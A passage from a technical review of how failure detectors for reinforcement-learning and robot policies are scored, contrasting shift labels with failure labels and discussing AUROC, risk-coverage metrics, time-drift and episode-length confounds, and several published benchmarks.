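A single setting can contribute to both shifted groups. Under failure labels, the heavy box provides 82 negatives and 18 positives, even though the setting as a whole is damaging. Some of the 82 may have succeeded by luck, so researchers can report alarms on successes separately for handled settings, where an alarm is unnecessary, and for damaging settings, where an operator might have wanted one.

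### The same alarms under two sets of labels

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 episodes, half of them under changed conditions, and a detector raises an alarm in 407 of them.

| Group | Episodes | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal success | 490 | 15 | 3.1% |
| Normal failure | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Shifted success | 300 | 240 | 80% |
| Shifted failure | 200 | 150 | 75% |

The next table scores these alarms under both sets of labels.

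| Score | Shift labels | Failure labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | (240 + 150) / 500 = 78% | (2 + 150) / 210 = 72% |
| False-alarm rate | (15 + 2) / 500 = 3.4% | (15 + 240) / 790 = 32% |
| Precision | 390 / 407 = 96% | 152 / 407 = 37% |

Recall hardly changes, but the false-alarm rate rises almost tenfold because the 240 alarms on shifted successes now count as false alarms. Once conditions have changed, the detector flags successes slightly more often than failures, so its alarms do not help an operator tell the two apart.

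If every alarm came in time, the detector would stop 407 episodes and prevent 152 failures, so it could still be worth using if a failure is at least 2.7 times as bad as a stop. The shift-label scores don't show this trade-off.

### What goes wrong without handled shifts

Dropping the 300 shifted successes makes a detector that reacts to almost any change look like an excellent failure detector. Recall stays at 72%, but the false-alarm rate falls to 15/490 (3.1%) and precision rises to 152/167 (91%).

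Keeping only the most severe settings has nearly the same effect. The two sets of labels then agree on almost every changed episode, so the test cannot distinguish a detector of change from a detector of failure.

Severe settings can also hide differences between detectors. In their study of transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues tested PEDM against their own detector, ACTI, which compares how well two models predict each transition forwards and backwards. At the mildest of five severity tiers, the AUROC on shift labels was 0.923 for ACTI and 0.827 for PEDM. At the strongest tiers, the gap was only 0.01 to 0.02.

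A demanding test set includes changes that look drastic but that the policy handles, such as a new background colour, and subtle changes that make it fail, such as a heavier box that looks the same.

Normal failures are also easy to leave out, though they may be the most common kind for a deployed agent. Jaeger and colleagues recommend removing a classifier's errors on ordinary images when the aim is to test detection of new classes, because those errors would make the result less clear. This makes sense for a narrow question about one kind of change.

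### The scores to report

No single score covers everything an operator needs to know, so it makes sense to report five.

| Score | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| AUROC, failures against all successes | Probability that a random failed episode scores above a random successful one, whatever the conditions |
| Within-setting AUROC | The same probability, but with both episodes from the same setting |
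| Alarm rate on handled shifts | Share of successful episodes under changed conditions that raise an alarm |
| Recall before the last preventable step | Share of preventable failures with an alarm while the fallback could still have worked |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve | Failure rate among episodes without an alarm, averaged over all thresholds |

Both AUROCs are computed from one score per episode, usually the highest score at any step. They measure only how well the detector ranks episodes, while the alarm rate on handled shifts and the timely recall depend on the threshold.

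Timely recall can be far below ordinary recall. If 60 of the 152 correct alarms in the example came too late, and all 210 failures were preventable, timely recall would be 92/210, or 44%, while ordinary recall would be 72%. In one test in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor caught 99% of failures with 3% false alarms, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure had begun. An alarm that late may still limit the damage or call for help.

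### Recognising the setting is not recognising the failure

A detector can get a high AUROC against all successes just by recognising the setting and giving higher scores to settings where the policy often fails, even if it has no information about how an episode is going.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate this with a language-model agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved one nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor gives every attempt at the easier task a score of 0.1 and every attempt at the harder task 0.9. There are 10 failures and 10 successes, so 100 pairs:

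- In 81 pairs, the failure is from the harder task and the success from the easier one. The predictor ranks all of these correctly.
- In 1 pair, it is the other way round, and the predictor is wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same task. These are ties and count as half.

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, but within each task it is exactly 0.5, so the predictor could not have helped anyone decide which attempt at a given task to stop.

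The effect grows with the number of tasks. In the larger collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of pairs compared different tasks or different agents. A predictor that used only each task's difficulty had an AUROC of up to 0.945 overall and 0.500 within tasks. Monitors that observed the attempt scored 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks early on, though they improved later. Robot tests usually have fewer settings, but the problem remains. If 20 settings each produce the same numbers of failures and successes, only 5% of pairs come from the same setting.

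The within-setting score is the average of the AUROCs calculated separately for each setting that produced both successes and failures. Settings where the policy always succeeds or always fails contribute nothing, and those with only one or two failures contribute mostly noise, so settings of intermediate difficulty are the most informative. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison only when there are at least five successes and five failures.

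A detector that recognises only the setting can still be useful. If the arm drops 90% of boxes above a certain weight, an operator should refuse all of them, and an alarm that means "heavy box" is enough. Recognising the setting raises the overall AUROC but not the within-setting AUROC, so a large gap between them suggests that the detector is better suited to deciding which jobs to accept than to interrupting them.

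The within-setting score a detector needs depends on the consequences of its errors. For Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' agents, stopping attempts early was worthwhile only when the score reached about 0.84 to 0.93, but the only consequence they considered was the computation used. For a robot that can injure someone, alarms might be worthwhile at a much lower score.

### Scores that rise on their own

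Many detectors give higher scores late in an episode even when nothing is wrong, for example because a dynamics model predicts less accurately once the robot touches something. If a fault starts partway through an episode and researchers compare that episode's scores before and after the fault starts, they can mistake this increase for detection of the fault.

For every faulty episode, Mittag and colleagues run a normal twin with the same seed and compare the two at the same step. If the fault starts at step 167, they compare the faulty episode's score at step 300 with the twin's score at step 300, not with the faulty episode's own score at step 100. This matched-time comparison cancels any drift common to both episodes.

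A null test measures how much the drift would have affected the results. Researchers take entirely normal episodes, label the later steps positive as though a fault had occurred, and compute the AUROC. A detector with no drift gets about 0.5.

In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues included a detector based on Lyapunov divergence, which measures how quickly similar trajectories move apart. The detector scored 0.812 on the null test. Its average AUROC over nine anomalies was 0.901 when they compared steps within an episode, but only 0.539 when they compared matched steps. PEDM's AUROC fell much less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

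The problem is common. In the later study, Mittag and colleagues found that 8 of 15 detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, separated early from late steps of normal episodes. Comparing unmatched steps can also distort conclusions about why a detector works. In a pilot with one policy and no matching, giving the detector access to the agent's actions seemed to raise AUROC by about 0.09, but the gain was 0.01 with matched steps and ten policies per environment.

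Comparing a changed episode with a matched normal episode still uses shift labels. A test that uses failure labels should compare a failed episode with a successful one from the same setting, at the same step.

Episode length then becomes the main reason a detector scores better than it should, as it was in Jadhav and colleagues' tests. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a robot policy replanned its movements a median of 13 times in successful episodes and 28 times in failed ones. The number of replans alone separated successes from failures perfectly (AUROC 1.000). A detector that uses the highest score in each episode also benefits, because longer episodes have more chances to produce a high score.

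Li, Fan and colleagues propose testing a clock as though it were a detector. Its score is the number of steps so far, and it goes through the same calibration as the real detectors. They also derive the best result that any alarm based only on elapsed time can achieve:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + D⁺), where D⁺ = max over τ of [F_S(τ) − F_F(τ)].

Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of successes that raise no alarm. F_S(τ) and F_F(τ) are the shares of successes and failures that have ended by step τ. If 90% of successes end by step 40 and every failure runs to step 50, then D⁺ is 0.9 and the limit is 0.95. In 21 of 25 published sets of robot episodes, the limit was at least 0.76.

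On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock had a balanced accuracy of 0.971, compared with 0.712 for FIPER, a published failure detector that uses the robot's images and planned actions. In a separate experiment with 816 new episodes, Li, Fan and colleagues changed only the rule for ending an episode, and the clock's balanced accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.965.

To remove this advantage, *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* picks a fixed step, keeps only the episodes still running, and checks which have already raised an alarm. The clock then scores exactly 0.5. FIPER scored 0.533 on the block-pushing task a quarter of the way to the time limit, so its result over whole episodes was weak evidence of early warning. This method has its own bias, because the successes still running at a late step are the slow ones. The paper acknowledges this but notes that a deployed monitor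 faces the same selection.

Comparing only within tasks matters here too. Jadhav and colleagues cut each episode off at the length of its task's shortest episode, which removes the clock's advantage within that task. But the cutoffs differ between tasks, so an episode's length after the cutoff still reveals which task the robot was doing. When Li, Fan and colleagues pooled the tasks in one such test, the clock still had an AUROC of 0.587.

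### Risk-coverage and its corrections

An operator may want to know how often the robot will fail without warning. Coverage is the share of episodes in which the detector raises no alarm, and selective risk is the failure rate among those episodes. In the worked example, the detector raises no alarm in 593 of the 1,000 episodes, so coverage is 59%. The robot fails in 58 of those 593, so selective risk is 9.8%, compared with a failure rate of 21% without a detector.

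A lower threshold reduces coverage and, if the detector works, reduces risk. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. Jaeger and colleagues used it because it reflects both how often the model fails and how well the detector ranks those failures.

AURC gives very large weight to failures that look most normal to the detector. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that a failure's weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases that look no more normal than that failure. With 1,000 episodes, the sample version of this formula gives a weight of about 7.5 to the most normal-looking failure and about 0.69 to one in the middle of the ranking. Zhou and colleagues also show that AURC estimates are generally biased in small samples, although the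 error shrinks as the sample grows.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that this weighting can give the better of two methods the worse score. On CIFAR-10, one method classified more accurately than another and ranked its errors better, but its AURC was worse. A few of its 446 errors caused the reversal, on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A robot test could go wrong in the same way if a faulty sensor recorded a few successful deliveries as failures.

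Subtracting the AURC of a perfect ranking, a variant called e-AURC, does not solve the problem. Traub and colleagues instead divide the missed failures by all cases, not just those without an alarm. This gives 58/1,000, or 5.8%, in the worked example. They call the average of this quantity over all levels of coverage AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. A failure's weight is now simply G, so the most normal-looking failure counts only twice as much as one in the middle. With a success rate of a,

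AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)².

Here AUROC compares failures with all successes. At the example's success rate of 79%, AUGRC would be 0.105 for a detector that scores inputs at random and 0.022 for a perfect one. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 methods on six image collections, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the collections.

AUGRC is unnecessary when every detector monitors the same frozen policy, because *a* in the formula is then the same for all of them and AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. It becomes useful when the policies differ or when some failures are worse than others. *UtilityBench* (2026) includes a proof that two systems can have identical AURC even though one makes more serious errors. AUGRC has the same weakness if every failure counts as 1, but researchers can replace the 1 with a measure of damage, so that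 a box dropped on someone's foot counts for more than a late delivery.

### Thresholds without failure data

A threshold set on normal episodes limits false alarms only under normal conditions. In the worked example, the detector flags 3.1% of successful episodes under normal conditions but 80% of those under shifted conditions. To guarantee how many failures a detector will catch, engineers would need to calibrate it on failed episodes as well as successful ones, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* notes.

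A sweep produces failed episodes, so engineers could use them to tune the threshold. It is less clear whether a threshold tuned on known faults works on new ones. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, tested this with image classifiers, using the classifiers' errors as labels. They combined 24 monitors with nine kinds of threat, such as new classes, blur and adversarial changes, and tuned each threshold on four different sets of images:

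- normal images only
- normal images and the threat the monitor would later face
- normal images and the eight other threats
- normal images and all nine threats

Thresholds worked best when the tuning set contained only normal images and the relevant threat, and adding the other eight threats made them worse. When the relevant threat was unknown, including other threats did not reliably help, and Dang and colleagues recommend using only normal images. This suggests that a threshold tuned on heavy boxes may work poorly for sensor delay, though the pattern may not hold for robots. Even the normal-only method needs some failures, because it relies on the classifier's errors on normal images. A policy that fails in 2% of normal episodes would need 5,000 episodes to produce 100 failures.

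The metric that engineers use to tune the threshold also matters, because F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can be high for a monitor that rejects everything. If 80% of the episodes in the tuning set are failures, flagging every episode gives a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. In 116 of Dang and colleagues' 864 initial experiments, tuning by F1 produced a threshold that rejected every test image. They avoided this by balancing the classes or by using the g-mean, √(recall × specificity), where specificity is the share of successes that raise no alarm. A monitor that rejects everything has a specificity of 0, so its g-mean is 0.

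### The mix of episodes

When episodes are labeled by whether the agent failed, the mix of normal and changed episodes affects recall as well as precision. The worked example has equal numbers of each. Suppose that only 1% of episodes in deployment involve a change, while the failure and alarm rates within each group stay the same. In 10,000 episodes, about 198 normal episodes and 40 changed ones would fail. The detector would catch 20% of the normal failures and 75% of the changed ones, or about 70 of 238. Its recall would drop from 72% to 29%, and only 17% of its alarms would be for episodes where the agent fails.

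Even these figures are uncertain, because the 20% comes from 2 alarms in 10 normal failures. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 6% to 51%, which puts recall in service between about 17% and 55%. Researchers should report alarm rates for each group so that operators can weight them by their own mix of failures. They should also run enough normal episodes to measure the alarm rate on normal failures, which may be the largest group in service.

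### Intervals over policies, not steps

Steps in the test are not independent, because successive steps resemble each other and all episodes from one policy reflect the same training run. If ten policies produce AUROCs with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.02. Treating 10,000 steps as independent would give about ±0.006, which is far too narrow.

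In their later study, Mittag and colleagues treat each policy as one observation and repeat the whole procedure for each, including fitting and calibrating the detectors. To get an interval, they resample the policies with replacement 10,000 times and recompute the average each time. When they compare two detectors, they take the difference on each policy first, which removes variation that affects both.

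For a claim about a single robot's policy, the episode is the right unit of analysis, and the number of failures usually limits how precisely a detector can be scored. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* reports an AUROC of 0.84 on a physical robot, with an interval from 0.64 to 1.00. Its monitors were trained on at most 11 failures for one task and 14 for the other. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a standard test produced only 14 failures in 500 episodes, and every interval that controlled for episode length included 0.5. The paper rightly treats this as too little data to show an effect, rather than as evidence of no effect.

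### Comparing scores after retraining

One objection to failure labels is that they change whenever engineers retrain the policy, which makes scores hard to compare between papers or versions. Suppose a policy fails in 200 changed episodes, the detector catches 150 of them, and retraining then fixes exactly those 150. The detector's recall on changed episodes falls from 75% to zero, although the robot is now safer. If the detector still reacts to the same conditions, its 150 correct alarms also become false alarms.

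The drop in recall correctly indicates that this detector no longer does anything useful for this policy. But recall alone would make it look as if the system got worse. Researchers should also report the number of failures without an alarm, which is 50 both before and after, and the number of successful episodes interrupted.

Scores also depend on the policy when the labels mark shift, because each policy visits different states. Mittag and colleagues tested a detector that measures how unusual each combination of state and action is. On HalfCheetah, its AUROC averaged 0.877 over ten policies, with an interval from 0.798 to 0.938, even though all ten came from the same training recipe and the labels marked only when a fault was present.

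A detector's AUROC on one policy is not comparable with another detector's AUROC on a different policy, so researchers can publish their frozen policies and labelled episodes to let others test new detectors on the same failures. To support broader claims, they can compare detectors on each of several policies and average the differences. The remaining drawback is the effort of collecting new labels, which is modest in a fast simulator but can be prohibitive on a physical robot.

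### When the detector changes the policy

Freezing the policy does not help if the detector is part of it, for instance if the policy network also learns to estimate its own uncertainty. As with the retrained classifiers described earlier, the detector can then raise its AUROC by making the policy worse. Average precision has the same flaw. Jaeger and colleagues note that when errors are the positives, average precision is typically highest at the start of training, when the classifier makes the most mistakes.

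Researchers can use AUGRC to settle such a comparison. Suppose an ordinary policy fails in 20% of episodes and a separate detector has an AUROC of 0.80. Training the policy and detector together raises the AUROC to 0.88, but the policy now fails in 30% of episodes. AUGRC is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.2² = 0.052 for the separate detector and 0.12 × 0.7 × 0.3 + ½ × 0.3² = 0.070 for the jointly trained one. Lower is better, so the separate detector is better despite its lower AUROC. Researchers have to run both policies under the same settings and seeds, and relabelling must not remove any setting that only one policy handles.

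A separate detector can also affect the policy by slowing it down. Mittag and colleagues measured 4 to 117 milliseconds per transition for DEXTER, the time-series detector from Nasvytis and colleagues, compared with about 0.002 milliseconds for ACTI. If the robot has to wait for the score before it acts, the delay changes the conditions in which the policy operates. Scoring recorded episodes afterwards would not show this effect, so the final test should run with the detector in place and its alarms disconnected from the fallback.

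## What reinforcement learning benchmarks count as a correct alarm

Most published benchmarks for reinforcement learning agents count an alarm as correct if the researchers had changed something, and several don't record how well the policy performed after the change. Haider and colleagues are an exception. They scored three detectors both on whether each one flagged a change and on whether its alarms came early enough to prevent an accident. A detector that did well on the first test often did poorly on the second.

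### One policy under five changes

Haider and colleagues trained the arm described earlier to carry a box to a target. They used the truncated quantile critics algorithm with hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed attempt by treating the place where the box ended up as the target. They then froze the policy and ran it for 100 episodes under normal conditions and 100 under each of five changes. The changes were doubling the box's dimensions, making it 20 times heavier, replacing it with a sphere, placing it near the edge of the table, and making it slide at 0.25 metres per second. Critical events are the dangerous falls that earlier sections called safety events.

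| Condition | Average return | Delivered | Not delivered | Episodes with a critical event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −7.0 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Large box | −48.5 | 14 | 86 | 52 |
| Heavy box | −19.4 | 82 | 18 | 30 |
| Sphere | −34.0 | 56 | 44 | 36 |
| Box near the edge | −20.2 | 89 | 11 | 12 |
| Moving box | −47.0 | 44 | 56 | 68 |

The policy completed the delivery in 285 of the 500 changed episodes, but at least 25 of these deliveries included a fall, because critical events outnumber missed deliveries under three of the changes. These totals imply that between 149 and 260 of the 500 episodes had neither a fall nor a missed delivery. Under shift labels, the correct output is still an alarm at every step of these episodes.

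The criterion also affects which changes look worst. The moving box lowered average return almost as much as the large box, but the arm delivered it three times as often.

### Similar AUROCs, different warnings

PEDM and the nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the straight-line distance to stored normal states, appeared earlier. The third detector uses an LSTM, a recurrent neural network, to predict the next several states and takes the prediction error as its score.

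The first evaluation used shift labels on every step. The last evaluation counted an alarm as a true positive only if it came early enough for the fallback to prevent the critical event. Each cell below lists, in order, a detector's AUROC on shift labels, its true-positive rate for timely alarms, and its false-positive rate.

| Change | Nearest neighbour | LSTM | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 0.99 / 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.98 |
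| Heavy box | 0.76 / 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.77 / 0.13 / 0.54 | 0.78 / 0.43 / 0.56 |
| Sphere | 0.97 / 0.58 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.69 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.81 / 0.98 |
| Box near the edge | 0.83 / 0.92 / 0.86 | 0.73 / 0.67 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.75 / 0.52 |
| Moving box | 0.95 / 0.18 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.32 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 0.29 / 1.00 |
| Average | 0.90 / 0.52 / 0.85 | 0.89 / 0.55 / 0.84 | 0.90 / 0.65 / 0.81 |

The detectors have nearly the same average AUROC but differ in how often they raise an alarm in time. With the heavy box, the AUROCs differ by only 0.02, but PEDM gave a timely warning four times as often as the nearest-neighbour detector. PEDM did better because it reacts when the box doesn't move as predicted. With the sphere, the two detectors other than PEDM often raised their first alarm after the fall.

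### The moving box and the do-nothing fallback

In the replays described earlier, Haider and colleagues found that stopping all the motors in time could have prevented 151 of the 198 critical events. The average warning needed ranged from about 10 steps for a box near the edge to 20 steps for the moving box.

For the moving box, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of 68 events, whichever step it stopped at. This is probably because the box keeps sliding after the arm stops. An alarm in one of the other 41 episodes may have been reasonable, even though stopping the arm could not have prevented the event.

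The 41 unpreventable events appear to count as misses. The published rates of 0.18, 0.32 and 0.29 match 12, 22 and 20 events out of 68, while no whole number out of 27 rounds to any of them. If the 41 do count as misses, no detector could have scored above 27/68, or 0.40, on the moving box. The rates for the other changes also fit a total that includes unpreventable events, so readers can calculate how many events each detector caught in time.

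| Change | Critical events | Preventable | Nearest neighbour | LSTM | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large box | 52 | 51 | 43 | 49 | 51 |
| Heavy box | 30 | 30 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 21 | 25 | 29 |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Moving box | 68 | 27 | 12 | 22 | 20 |
| Total | 198 | 151 | 90 | 108 | 122 |

PEDM caught 81% of the preventable events, the LSTM 72% and the nearest-neighbour detector 60%. These figures are much better than you would expect from the published averages, so the detectors' main weakness is their false alarms.

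### Which episodes count as negatives

The paper defines true positives and false negatives precisely, but says only that true negatives and false positives are calculated "in the opposite way". It is unclear whether the negatives are normal episodes, changed episodes without a critical event, or both.

The negatives appear to be changed episodes alone. If they were normal episodes, each detector's false-positive rate would be the same in every row, but the nearest-neighbour detector's ranges from 0.40 to 1.00. If they were a mix of both, a rate of 1.00 for the large box would require an alarm in all 100 normal episodes. The heavy-box rate would then be at least 100/170, or 0.59, which is higher than any of the published heavy-box rates. All 15 published rates match whole numbers of changed episodes without a critical event, such as 28, 38 and 39 out of 70 for the heavy box.

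On this reading, PEDM raised an alarm in 227 of the 302 changed episodes that had no critical event, which is nearly two false alarms for every event it could have helped to prevent. Not all of these alarms were needless. At least 34 of the 48 large-box episodes without a critical event were failed deliveries. An alarm in one of those episodes counts as false because stopping the arm would not have prevented a fall, but an operator might still have wanted to know about the failed delivery.

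The true-positive rate is below the false-positive rate in 12 of the 15 comparisons, but this does not show that the detectors are worse than guessing, because the two rates are not directly comparable. In an episode with a critical event, an alarm must come early to count as a true positive, but an episode without one has no such deadline, so presumably an alarm at any step counts as false. A detector that raised alarms at random would then tend to have a higher false-positive rate than true-positive rate.

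The timed scoring also gives no false-alarm rate for whole episodes under normal conditions, which an operator would see most often.

### What one task and one fallback can show

The experiment by Haider and colleagues shows that detectors with an average AUROC of 0.90 can still be poor at deciding when to stop a robot. It cannot show how common this is, because they tested only one policy on one task, with one severity for each change.

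The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the two evaluations differ in more than their labels. The first scores steps over all thresholds and uses normal steps as negatives. The timed evaluation scores episodes at a fixed threshold, with a deadline and apparently with different negatives. An AUROC comparing changed episodes that had a critical event with those that didn't would have been a cleaner test, but the paper does not report one.

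Some differences between detectors are also too small to trust. For the box near the edge, the nearest-neighbour detector leads PEDM by only two episodes. PEDM is clearly better for the heavy box, with 13 timely warnings out of 30 compared with 3.

The results also depend on the fallback. If the arm lowered the box to the table instead of freezing, the deadlines would move and some of the 47 unpreventable events might become preventable. A clumsy fallback could also cause new falls. The paper concludes that OOD detection is "overly sensitive but not very specific", and it leaves open how to tell which unfamiliar situations are dangerous.

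### What other benchmarks change and label

| Benchmark | What changes | What counts as positive | Does the policy meet the change? | Return under the change reported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) | Physics in CartPole and Pendulum, images in Pong | Observations from changed versions in which the trained model fails | Yes | No |
| Danesh and Fern (2021) | Four sensor faults and four dynamics faults in seven environments | Every step after the fault begins | Yes | Yes, as an average for each fault |
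| Haider and colleagues (2024) | The box's size, weight, shape, position or motion | Every step of a changed episode; separately, critical events | Yes | Yes, with deliveries and critical events |
| Mittag and colleagues, *OOD-RL-Bench* (July 2026) | Nine anomalies in LunarLander | Every step after the anomaly begins | For four of the nine | No, only the normal return |
| Mittag and colleagues, later study of six environments | Four anomalies in the main comparison | Every step after the anomaly begins | For one of the four | No |

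Nasvytis and colleagues define their task as identifying any type of anomaly in the environment, and the definition does not mention performance. They add noise whose errors persist from step to step, like those caused by a smudge on a camera lens. In their one-step version, each noise value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus a new random amount. In their illustrated examples, noise is present before and after the change, and only its correlation over time is new. They chose such changes because detectors that check one step at a time are likely to miss them.

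In two of the settings, the noise affects what the agent observes or how the environment's state evolves, so it could affect performance. In the simplest setting, the agent observes only the noise, and the environment's state stays constant whatever the agent does. An alarm there can be correct under shift labels, but it cannot prevent a failure. This setting tests whether a detector can use patterns over time.

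Nasvytis and colleagues also describe the tests in the 2023 paper that introduced PEDM. The tests changed the physics of four simulated control tasks, for instance by altering gravity or multiplying the speed of all the agent's body parts by a constant, and scored the detectors by AUROC.

### A benchmark that keeps only failures

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro come closest to choosing changes by the harm they do, because they kept only changes under which the trained model failed. They varied properties such as gravity, mass and pole length, mostly from a tenth to ten times the normal value in CartPole and from a twentieth to twenty times in Pendulum, and they corrupted the images in Pong.

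The paper does not give a criterion for failure or the returns used to select the versions, so a reader cannot tell how badly the policy did. It also discards the versions the policy handled, which a test of failure detection needs.

The CartPole scores are also hard to compare because the results list each method's best scores, mostly on different versions of the task. The ensemble's best AUROC of 0.993 came from one trial with a pole four times the normal length, and its average over five trials was 0.883. Dropout and DropConnect also estimate uncertainty by randomly disabling parts of the network that chooses the actions, so the methods monitor different policies, which may fail under different conditions.

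### Returns that contradict the AUROCs

Danesh and Fern applied each fault while the policy was running and published the policy's average return. The sensor faults were noise, a dead sensor, a wrong calibration and gradual drift. The dynamics faults were wind from either side, altered gravity and altered body parts or motors. The table averages the returns over each group of four faults. The AUROCs are averages over the four prediction models that Danesh and Fern tested, each predicting one step ahead.

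| Environment | Normal return | Return, sensor faults | Return, dynamics faults | AUROC, sensor faults | AUROC, dynamics faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −79 | −94 | −111 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| CartPole | 500 | 435 | 409 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| LunarLander | 214 | 147 | 104 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Ant | 3,297 | 2,186 | 2,009 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,821 | 2,070 | 2,005 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Hopper | 2,678 | 1,896 | 1,539 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
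| Walker2D | 2,241 | 1,698 | 1,450 | 0.93 | 0.81 |

In all seven environments, the dynamics faults reduced the return more and were harder to detect. The pattern was roughly reversed on the robot arm, where the three changes that caused the most failed deliveries were also the easiest to detect. How easily a change is detected therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does.

The pattern partly reflects the choice of severities. Danesh and Fern corrupted at most 20% of the sensor readings and avoided faults that quickly made the policy crash. An average return also does not identify which episodes failed. In LunarLander, an average of 104 could come from uniformly poor landings or from a mix of good landings and crashes. The researchers could identify the failures by applying a return limit to each episode they already ran.

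Their stated aim is to raise an alarm before a disaster, and they present being able to detect changed dynamics "while the agent is able to perform as well as before" as an advance. This aim differs from failure detection, because under failure labels an alarm in such an episode would be false unless the agent later failed.

### OOD-RL-Bench

Mittag and colleagues built *OOD-RL-Bench*, a framework to which researchers can add detectors, anomalies and environments. They demonstrate it with one policy for LunarLander, a simulation in which a spacecraft fires one of three engines, or none, at each step. The state is eight numbers that describe the spacecraft's position, speed, tilt and leg contacts. They trained the policy for 210,000 steps, and it averaged a return of about 230 over 30 normal episodes. They then fitted eight detectors to 30 normal episodes and tested each anomaly in 20 episodes.

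PEDM had the highest average AUROC, 0.874, followed by a detector that computes summary statistics over a window of recent states, at 0.839. Kernel density estimation, which measures how common similar states were in the normal data, averaged 0.730, and ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720. An autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each input and scores the error, averaged 0.705, and Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.649. Lyapunov divergence (0.539) and CUSUM (0.495), which accumulates small deviations over time, were close to chance.

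The next table gives the best AUROC for each anomaly and how many steps, out of a possible 334, the detector with that score took to raise an alarm. All comparisons use the matched-time method described earlier.

| Anomaly | Injection | Best detector | AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sensor noise | Post-hoc | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings dropped to zero | Post-hoc | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
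| Readings shuffled in time | Post-hoc | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden offset | Post-hoc | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | Post-hoc | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck actuator | Live | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Scaled dynamics | Live | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Gradual drift in dynamics | Live | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |
| Dynamics scaled only for one action | Live | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |

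All four near-perfect scores are for post-hoc changes, which the policy never encountered, so detecting them could not have prevented a failure. On the four anomalies that could have affected the landing, the highest AUROC was 0.927, from a detector that usually raised its alarm near the end of the episode.

The hardest anomaly altered the spacecraft's motion only when the policy fired the main engine. PEDM had an AUROC of only 0.636 and raised no alarm before the end of any of the 20 episodes, although it should suit this case because its predictions depend on the action. CUSUM was the fastest, at 146 steps on average, but its AUROC of 0.470 was below chance, so its speed is not evidence that it detected the anomaly.

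In the stuck-actuator test, an engine that repeats an old command pushes the spacecraft into unusual positions, which kernel density estimation detects. Mittag and colleagues caution that the method detects the consequences of the broken actuator, not the fault itself. Those consequences may matter more to an operator, but the benchmark results do not show whether they included a bad landing.

### Why a rising AUROC does not show where failure begins

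Mittag and colleagues also tested PEDM on scaled dynamics at five severities. Severity σ multiplies each change of state by 1 + 1.5σ.

| Severity σ | Multiplier | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 0.695 |
| 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 0.564 |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 0.397 |
| 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 0.287 |
| 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 0.170 |

It is tempting to read this as a gradual approach to failure, but PEDM's score would rise even if the policy coped perfectly. Suppose the model predicts the normal change of state, Δs, exactly. If the multiplier is k, the observed change is kΔs, so the squared prediction error is

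‖kΔs − Δs‖² = (k − 1)² ‖Δs‖².

For the same movement, going from the mildest to the strongest severity multiplies this error by (1.20/0.15)², or 64. The formula does not include the return or the quality of the landing. The policy affects which movements occur, but a successful correction can produce a large error, just as a crash can.

PEDM could have similar AUROC curves for two policies even if one starts to fail at a multiplier of 1.3 and the other only above 2.2. No particular AUROC, such as 0.8 or 0.9, marks the limit of what a policy can handle. Finding that limit requires measuring the return or the failure rate at each severity, and the paper reports neither.

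AUROC can also fall as a change becomes more severe. In Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's Pong experiments, the ensemble's average AUROC on blurred images fell from 0.897 to 0.859 and then 0.834 as the blur increased. On pixelated images, it fell from 0.823 to 0.634 at the next severity level. The trained model had failed on all of these versions, so the falling scores do not mean that the agent was safer.

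### More policies, but mostly post-hoc faults

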